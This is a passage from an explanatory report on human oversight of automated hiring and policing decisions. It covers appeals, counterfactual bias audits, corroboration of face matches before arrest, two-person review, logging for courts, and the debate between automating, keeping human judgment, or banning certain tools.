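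Appeals can correct few mistakes, because most people won't appeal. If 5% of the 70 suitable people left off the shortlist appealed, only three or four would get another look. Even fewer will appeal if employers don't send the notices, which may be one reason New York City received so few complaints.

The appeal should go to someone who hasn't seen the first decision and can judge the application without the score. An explanation may not help that reviewer. Gaube and colleagues cite a hiring experiment in which explanations didn't reduce the harm from incorrect AI advice. An appeal is also of little use if the employer has already filled the job, or if the explanation only tells the applicant that other candidates were a better match.

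The EDPS recommends using feedback from the people affected to improve the system. If an applicant wins an appeal because of a garbled transcript, the employer should look for other garbled transcripts, including those of applicants who never complained.

### Looking for the decisions that bias changed

Random samples and appeals both miss most wrongly rejected applicants. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (Barach, 2026) proposes a way to choose which decisions a person should review first. An auditor scores each application twice, the second time with details such as sex, race and age changed to those of the favoured group. If the score rises sharply, those details were holding the applicant back.

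In the main test, applicants counted as "harmed" if the software rejected them but would have advanced them with the details changed. Reviewing the 5% of decisions with the largest changes in score would have found 55% of these applicants, compared with 6% if the same number of decisions had been reviewed at random.

The test used US census data, not hiring records. Barach trained a simple model to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year, and treated a prediction of high income as a decision to advance. The model had direct access to sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over. Of about 14,650 test decisions, roughly 130 (0.9%) counted as harmed.

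The comparison with random review is less informative than it looks, because the second score already identifies the 130 or so rejections that would have become advancements. An auditor could read only those cases and skip the ranking. The test also included no human reviewers and defined harm entirely by the model's own scores, so it can't show whether a recruiter would have considered these people suitable.

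The method tests only the characteristics, and clues to them, that the auditor thinks to change. When Barach reversed every decision that changing these details would have altered, women's selection rate rose from 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Education and working hours also differed between the groups and explained part of the gap. An employer could easily add this audit to random sampling, since it needs only two scores per application. The employer would still need sampling to find people the software had misjudged for other reasons.

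### Corroborating a lead before an arrest

Police departments can require officers to find evidence that doesn't depend on a system's match or flag before they arrest anyone, as Detroit's settlement requires for face matches.

An invented example shows why the evidence has to be independent. Suppose a face search gives the police a suspect who has a 20% chance of being the offender. They hold a line-up in which a witness would pick the real offender 80% of the time, but an innocent lookalike 50% of the time. If the witness picks the suspect, the chance that the suspect is the offender rises to only 29%.

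Suppose the police instead check whether the suspect was in the city that day. Records would confirm this 95% of the time if the suspect is the offender, and 10% of the time if the suspect is innocent. A positive result raises the chance that the suspect is the offender to 70%. That still isn't proof, but the check would clear nine out of ten innocent suspects. It could have helped Kimberlee Williams and Angela Lipps, who were in other states when the crimes happened.

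The best evidence for requiring corroboration is the *Washington Post*'s investigation of eight wrongful arrests, but it covered only cases that went wrong, so it can't show how many arrests the requirement would prevent overall. Officers can also mistake a second version of the same evidence for corroboration. For example, if a bank investigator finds a name through facial recognition and passes it to the police, a detective learns very little by running another face search.

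When a system flags a vehicle because it fits a smuggling pattern, an obstructed number plate may justify the stop, but it doesn't corroborate the suspicion. For that, the officer needs a fact that makes smuggling more likely, such as a false account of the journey.

### Two people checking a match

The AI Act's two-person check on facial recognition matches depends on the two people judging independently. Suppose each officer would accept 40% of false matches and 90% of correct ones. If they judge independently and both must agree, they will accept 16% of the false matches and 81% of the correct ones. The second officer prevents many wrongful stops but also causes police to miss some wanted people.

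If the second officer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the figures stay at 40% and 90%. Even officers who work separately may make the same mistakes, because a strong resemblance can fool both. The EDPS distinguishes reviewers who work one after the other from those who work in parallel without knowing each other's view. Parallel review encourages independent thinking, and sequential review suits decisions that allow more time.

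In the London trials, officers on the street made a second check, but this mostly added stops because they overruled the control room only when it had decided not to stop someone. Requiring the control room and the street officers to agree on each stop would have prevented this. It wouldn't prevent the problem in Gaube and colleagues' hiring example, where each overseer might rely on the other to be careful.

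### Logs that a court can follow

A court can't tell whether evidence was independent, or whether two officers judged separately, unless it knows what happened and in what order. The log should let a defendant learn the facts listed earlier, such as the original image or the reason for a flag. For a face match, it should also record:

- the database or watchlist, the software version and the threshold
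- the score of every candidate returned
- each officer's judgment, the reason for it and the time they recorded it
- the evidence police gathered afterwards

Gaube and colleagues borrow a stricter standard from aviation. Their air traffic control example includes logs that nobody can alter and tools for replaying an incident. Police could keep the software in a form that lets a defence expert repeat the search. Pymetrics couldn't re-create all of its old results, so a police force would have to plan for repeat searches from the start. For live cameras, the log needs to cover only the alerts, so the force wouldn't have to keep every face that passes.

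A log doesn't prevent a bad stop, and it helps the defence only if the police disclose it. It could also leave out the most important step. Joel Babb could have recorded everything he did when he stopped Alek Schott, but not why the Border Patrol had picked Schott's car, because Babb didn't know. The log therefore has to begin with the agency that first acted on the flag.

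## Should more of these decisions be automated, or fewer?

Human reviewers miss many of a machine's mistakes, and people disagree about how to respond. Some would automate decisions wherever the machine does better than a person. Others would give reviewers the time and authority to judge each case properly. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) proposes making public bodies show that a tool works before they use it, instead of relying on individual reviewers. Some civil liberties groups would ban certain police tools.

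### Let the machine decide where it does better

The best evidence for automating more comes from the 15 firms mentioned earlier, where managers who often overrode a hiring test recruited worse workers. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) studied about 266,000 people whom these firms hired for simple service jobs, similar to data entry or call-centre work. The firms gradually introduced an online test that rated applicants green, yellow or red. Managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they preferred. The researchers judged recruits mainly by how long they stayed, because half of the workers who left did so within 99 days. Recruits stayed about 25% longer once a firm had introduced the test.

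The researchers counted an exception for each pair of applicants in the same pool where the manager hired the lower-rated one and not the higher-rated one. They divided the total by the largest number of exceptions possible for that pool. Suppose five green and five yellow applicants compete for three jobs, and the manager hires two greens and one yellow. Three greens went unhired while a yellow got a job, which makes three exceptions. Hiring three yellows would have made 15, so the manager's rate is 20%, close to the median in the study.

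Managers whose exception rate was one standard deviation higher hired people who left 6% to 7% sooner. When a manager passed over a green applicant for a red one and then hired the green applicant in a later month, the green hire stayed about 14% longer than the red one. If managers had good private reasons for their exceptions, the red hires should have stayed at least as long.

The firms didn't randomly choose which managers could override the test, so other differences between managers may explain part of the result. The study also had no data on job offers, so a manager who hired a yellow applicant after every green one had declined would look like one who had ignored the test. The pattern was the same in pools with plenty of green applicants, where it is less likely that all of them declined. But no firm tried hiring strictly by the ratings, and these managers didn't supervise the people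 they hired, so they had little chance to learn from their mistakes.

*Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) reports an experiment at a large company that was hiring software engineers. An algorithm was trained on past applications and whether they had led to offers. It scored about 40,000 new applicants and selected roughly 800 whose estimated chance of an offer was at least 10%. The company guaranteed interviews to a random half of the 800. Recruiters screened everyone else as usual, and the interviewers didn't know how any candidate had been selected.

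Recruiters would have rejected roughly 30% of the algorithm's choices. When the company interviewed such candidates anyway, 37% passed. According to Cowgill, they were 14% more likely to pass than candidates whom both the recruiters and the algorithm favoured. They were also more likely to accept an offer, and they wrote more code once hired, though lines of code are a rough measure of how good a programmer is. The 2020 draft is missing some comparison figures, so these results are provisional.

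The algorithm had learned from the company's decisions, yet it picked more people from non-elite colleges and more without referrals. Cowgill attributes this to the recruiters' inconsistency. If recruiters usually reject people from little-known colleges but occasionally interview a few, and those few do well, an algorithm can learn that the usual rule is wrong. If recruiters had rejected all of them, the algorithm would have copied the prejudice.

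This is the design from the previous section, in which software can advance applicants but not reject them, and here it seems to have worked. The company would hire any engineer who was good enough, so giving one applicant an extra interview didn't take a job from another. But the experiment doesn't support automatic rejection. The 800 applicants made up about 30% of the company's hires from this pool, and the other 70% or so were people the algorithm had scored below 10%. If the company had rejected everyone under that threshold, it would have lost most of these hires. It had chosen the threshold to suit its interview capacity, and rejecting applicants below a lower threshold would have lost fewer of them.

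*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) studies automated job interviews. About 70,000 people applied for entry-level customer service jobs in the Philippines through a recruitment company. The company randomly assigned eligible applicants to a human interviewer, an AI that spoke with them, or a choice between the two. A recruiter then reviewed the interview and a standard test and decided whether to make an offer. The main comparison excludes people who had a choice and covers 53,660 applications, according to *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*.

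Of the applicants assigned to the AI, 9.73% received an offer, compared with 8.70% of those assigned to a human. The applicants assigned to the AI were also 17% more likely to get a job and stay at least a month. The company's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

Recruiters gave higher scores to the AI's interviews than to their own. They may have been more lenient, but leniency would tend to produce recruits who leave sooner, and people in the AI group who accepted an offer were 6% more likely to still be in the job a month later. In a revised version of their paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) credit the AI with interviews that were more consistent but still responsive to each applicant, and they find no decline in recruits' productivity. The results come from one company, one country and one kind of job. After the study, Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the recruitment company.

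Chicago Booth's *Does AI Beat Humans at Recruiting?* describes the study as an evaluation of "machine screening". That overstates the software's role, because the software asked the questions and people judged the answers. None of these studies measured a fully automated hiring decision.

| Study | What the software did | What people still decided | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffman and colleagues | Rated every applicant | Whom to hire | Hiring strictly by the rating |
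| Cowgill | Gave some applicants an interview | Whether to interview the others, and whom to hire | Automatic rejection |
| Jabarian and Henkel | Conducted interviews | Whom to hire | Software that judges the interviews |

People might want a right to a human decision even if a machine would make fewer mistakes. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) argues against a general right. Huq writes mainly about decisions by the state, though he counts hiring among the tasks that machines could do. He doubts that accuracy can justify the right, because machines often predict better than people. He accepts that people value taking part in decisions about them, but points out that the law often has them do so through a lawyer. He also argues that human officials, like machines, treat people as members of groups, and that a right each person must claim separately does little about the power that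 governments and large companies gain from their data.

Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated" machine decision, one that rests on sound data and respects privacy, equality and due process. He wouldn't use machines for moral judgments, or where nothing measurable corresponds to what the organisation wants to predict. This last limit may rule out more hiring tools than it appears to. Cowgill's algorithm, for example, predicted who would get an offer rather than who would do the job well.

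### Keep a human decision

Binns (2022), in *Human Judgment in algorithmic loops*, defends human decisions by appealing to "individual justice", the idea that someone should assess each case on its own merits, without comparing it with earlier cases or generalising from them. Binns argues that only human judgment can meaningfully provide this.

Suppose an applicant left work for five years to look after a parent. A tool may mark her down because past recruits with gaps in their CVs tended to quit sooner. The developer could add a field for carers, but the tool would then just compare her with past carers. A recruiter could ask about the five years and decide they don't matter for the job.

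A recruiter who spends one minute on an applicant's CV is generalising too, and may reject everyone with a career gap. The argument supports a careful human decision, which many applicants don't get now. Careful judgment also makes decisions less consistent. If one recruiter forgives the gap and another doesn't, two people with the same history get different results. Green describes a similar dilemma for police officers and social workers, who must apply the same rules to everyone but also respond to individual circumstances.

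Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that automated decisions often rely too much on what an organisation can quantify, and that this changes the decision itself. A police force that wants to help people at risk of violence might rank them by their number of arrests, because that is what its records contain. Adding a human reviewer may not undo that change. Solove and Matsumi also observe that people often review algorithmic output badly.

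People also want to be able to explain themselves. A driver with a good explanation for an overnight trip needs someone who will listen and can drop the matter. Older software could accept only the explanations its designers had planned for. Language models have weakened this argument for keeping a person involved, because an AI interviewer can ask a job applicant follow-up questions and respond to answers nobody anticipated. It is less clear that the model would give those answers the right weight, or that the applicant could hold anyone to the model's reasons.

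Evidence on what applicants want is mixed. Green cites research in which people considered algorithmic decisions less fair than human ones and found being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. But the University of Kansas' *Job applicants suspicious of AI, so less said the better, research shows* describes an experiment in which nearly 250 people applied for a role online and learned whether they had succeeded. Their ratings of fairness didn't seem to depend on whether they were told that the decision was made by an algorithm, a manager, or a manager using an algorithm.

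In the Philippine experiment, 78% of applicants who had a choice picked the AI interviewer. Reports of gender discrimination were less common with the AI (3.3% compared with 6.0%). But 5% of applicants ended their AI interview because they didn't want to talk to a machine. All the applicants knew that a person would make the decision, so their choices are weak evidence of how they would feel about automated rejection. In *Better Together* (2025), a study that added an AI interview to ordinary screening, only about a quarter of the people invited completed it. The interview took 30 to 40 minutes, so many may have objected to the time rather than the AI.

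Some applicants have reason to prefer a machine. In a field experiment by Avery and co-authors, AI assessment narrowed the gap between women's and men's application completion rates. Their survey suggests that women expected human assessors to be biased. When the researchers gave human assessors the AI's scores, the gender gap in the assessments also closed. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* suggests that the public, which prefers human decisions, may eventually demand AI ones. But preferences are a poor guide to fairness if applicants can't see how well the recruiter or the software judges them.

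### Put institutions in charge

Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, proposed laws, official guidance and manuals for particular tools. Twenty restrict "solely" automated decisions. Others require more of the reviewer. Washington State, for example, lets public agencies use facial recognition in some cases, but requires "meaningful human review" of high-impact decisions.

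Green concludes from research on how people work with algorithms that people can't reliably provide the oversight these policies require. The studies described earlier mostly support this, though the results from Danish recruiters and London officers suggest that human review has some value.

Green also argues that requiring human oversight can make a faulty tool look acceptable, and lets agencies and suppliers shift the blame to junior staff. In the *Bridges* case, for example, South Wales Police cited its officers' checks as a reason not to worry about its software, without having properly investigated the software for bias, but the court wasn't persuaded.

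His alternative has two stages. First, an agency would have to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision, with evidence that the tool improves human decisions and that any planned oversight works. If the tool violates fundamental rights or can't be trusted, the agency shouldn't use it, even with a human reviewer. Second, the agency would publish its justification, and couldn't use the tool until the public had reviewed and approved it. Under this scheme, Chicago's police would have had to explain what commanders should do with the list of people at risk of violence before anyone received it.

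It is harder to see how this would work for private employers. A company has no electorate, and asking the public to approve every recruitment tool would be impractical. A regulator could approve each product once, but the same product can be set to make recommendations for one employer and final decisions for another. In Germany, works councils already have a say in a company's selection guidelines, including when the company uses AI, but they represent its current staff, not the applicants the tool rejects.

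Institutions can fail in the same ways as individual reviewers. Avon and Somerset Police's ethics group never met, and New York City's enforcement department missed most of the potential violations that auditors found. Unlike a recruiter with a pile of CVs, an approving body can spend weeks on one tool, ask for an experiment and look for patterns across thousands of cases. But if it approves a bad tool, the mistake affects everyone the tool scores.

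Public approval doesn't guarantee accuracy. Huq cites Flint, Michigan, which used machine learning to find defective water pipes. The tool was highly effective, but in 2018 the city dropped it under pressure from residents and went back to relying on human judgment, after which it found far fewer bad pipes. In policing, a majority might also approve a tool whose mistakes fall on a minority.

Although Huq is more favourable to automation than Green, he also prefers to review whole systems. In Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong*, he warns that individual appeals can increase the number of errors. If 100 rejected applicants appeal and the software was right about 90 of them, a reviewer who judges 80% of cases correctly will advance eight of the ten who were wrongly rejected, but also 18 who were rightly rejected. The number of errors rises from ten to 20. An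 employer might still think the appeals worthwhile, because an interviewer can turn down the 18, but without appeals the ten would have had no chance.

### Ban some uses

If neither officers nor institutions can make a tool safe, the remaining option is not to use it. *Automated Racism* (2025), a report by Amnesty International UK, called for a ban on predictive policing. Statewatch, the civil liberties group that published Ferris and Lyall's report, has also campaigned against it. Both groups object mainly to the feedback loop described earlier, in which past policing directs more police attention to the same communities. An officer who reviews the output can't correct for crimes elsewhere that nobody recorded.

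Liberty's *Predictive policing* takes a more conditional position, under which police could keep a predictive tool that met all its requirements. Liberty wants independent testing before any force uses an AI system, continuous monitoring afterwards, and a ban on systems that turn out to be unsafe or discriminatory. It wants a named person to be responsible for every AI-assisted decision, and anyone affected to have the right to know about the decision and challenge it. It also wants forces to keep a traceable record of how each system reached its decisions.

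A ban is easier to enforce than a duty to review carefully, because an inspector can find out whether a police force has bought a program much more easily than whether its officers think before they follow it. But the ban's wording matters, since a force may be able to avoid the EU's ban by adding other evidence to a profile.

Some American cities have gone further and banned some of these tools. In 2019, San Francisco barred its police and other city agencies from using facial recognition, and in 2020, Santa Cruz, California, banned predictive policing. New Orleans banned facial recognition in 2020 but two years later allowed its police to use it again to investigate violent crimes. The *Washington Post* reported in 2024 that officers in San Francisco and Austin had got around their cities' bans by asking other forces to run face searches for them.

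If a police forecast is banned, officers go back to using their own judgment, which can create the same feedback loop without software. The case for a ban therefore depends on the tool. It is strong for lists of people who haven't done anything to justify police attention and for forecasts of drug crime, where the loop is most dangerous, but weaker for burglary forecasts.

Police leaders, including Metropolitan Police commissioner Mark Rowley, object to waiting for legislation. Rowley would presumably like a ban even less. Without live facial recognition, some of the people his force has arrested would have stayed at large, although the police would have found others by different means.

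Reformers make a different objection. *AI to Advance Criminal Justice Reform* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) attributes the stalled reforms in New York partly to the extra material they give overstretched staff to examine. A court-appointed monitor is still reporting problems with how the city's police carry out stops. Chohlas-Wood, a former director of analytics at the New York police, argues that hiring enough staff for the extra work would cost too much and that technology could make policing fairer. Software might, for instance, read every stop report and flag stops with no clear legal reason. A ban on all police AI would also block this use. An officer facing discipline because the software wrongly flagged a stop would have the same reasons as a driver to want a proper human review.

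### Where the positions part

Anyone who wants to automate a decision needs to know how often the tool gets it wrong. Cowgill could measure part of this because the company interviewed people its recruiters would have rejected. An employer that doesn't interview a random sample of low scorers has little evidence that its tool rejects the right people. Police have no equivalent test, because they can't ethically stop drivers at random to find out whom the software missed.

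People also disagree about what to compare the machine with. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 applicants are suitable. A tool misses 300 of them, hurried recruiters miss 500, and recruiters who spend ten minutes on each application miss 150. Supporters of automation compare the tool with the hurried recruiters and conclude that it would help 200 people. Defenders of human judgment compare it with the careful recruiters and conclude that it would harm 150. The careful review would take about 1,667 hours. If the employer won't pay for that and no law requires it, the hurried recruiters are the fairer comparison. The machine should also be judged as it is used in practice, and Green complains that the algorithms governments use tend to be worse than the ones their supporters have in mind.

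The answer depends partly on whether a decision involves the state's power to detain people. A rejected applicant can usually try elsewhere, unless other employers use the same tool, but a driver can't refuse a police stop. Huq adapts an example from the philosopher Martin Smith to help explain why statistics may not be enough. Suppose a laptop's screensaver is blue 90% of the time. Its owner, who is out, believes the screen is blue because of those odds, while a friend believes it because she can see it. If the screen turns out not to be blue, the owner was unlucky, but something must have gone wrong with the friend's eyesight.

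An officer who arrests a driver because most people with that travel pattern are smugglers would believe the driver guilty whether or not that driver had smuggled anything. Arrests made on that basis would also give drivers less reason to obey the law, because their own conduct would make less difference to whether they were arrested. Huq doesn't think this justifies a general right to a human decision, since most official uses of machine learning predict events rather than assign blame. It is still a good reason to require evidence about the particular person before an arrest, but not to forbid a forecast that only helps decide where to put street lights.

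A human step can also limit how often the state uses its powers. Huq notes that relying entirely on machines makes each use cheaper. If an officer has to spend ten minutes on each driver the software flags, the force will act on fewer flags, even if the officer is no better than the software at telling guilty drivers from innocent ones. Whether this limit is good depends on what it restricts, and few people would want it to reduce the number of job interviews.

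Finally, a trial is less risky if the organisation can undo it. *"Cyborg Justice" and the Risk of Technological–Legal Lock-In* (Crootof, 2019) warns that technology and law can become hard to change together. If courts came to accept a certain face-match score as sufficient grounds for a stop, police training and suppliers' contracts might be built around that score, and correcting it would mean changing the training and contracts too. Employers face a simpler version of the problem when they let their recruiters go and lose the skill of judging applications. An employer could preserve that skill by having people read every application for one vacancy in ten. An employer that can't afford this couldn't return to human judgment for every vacancy.
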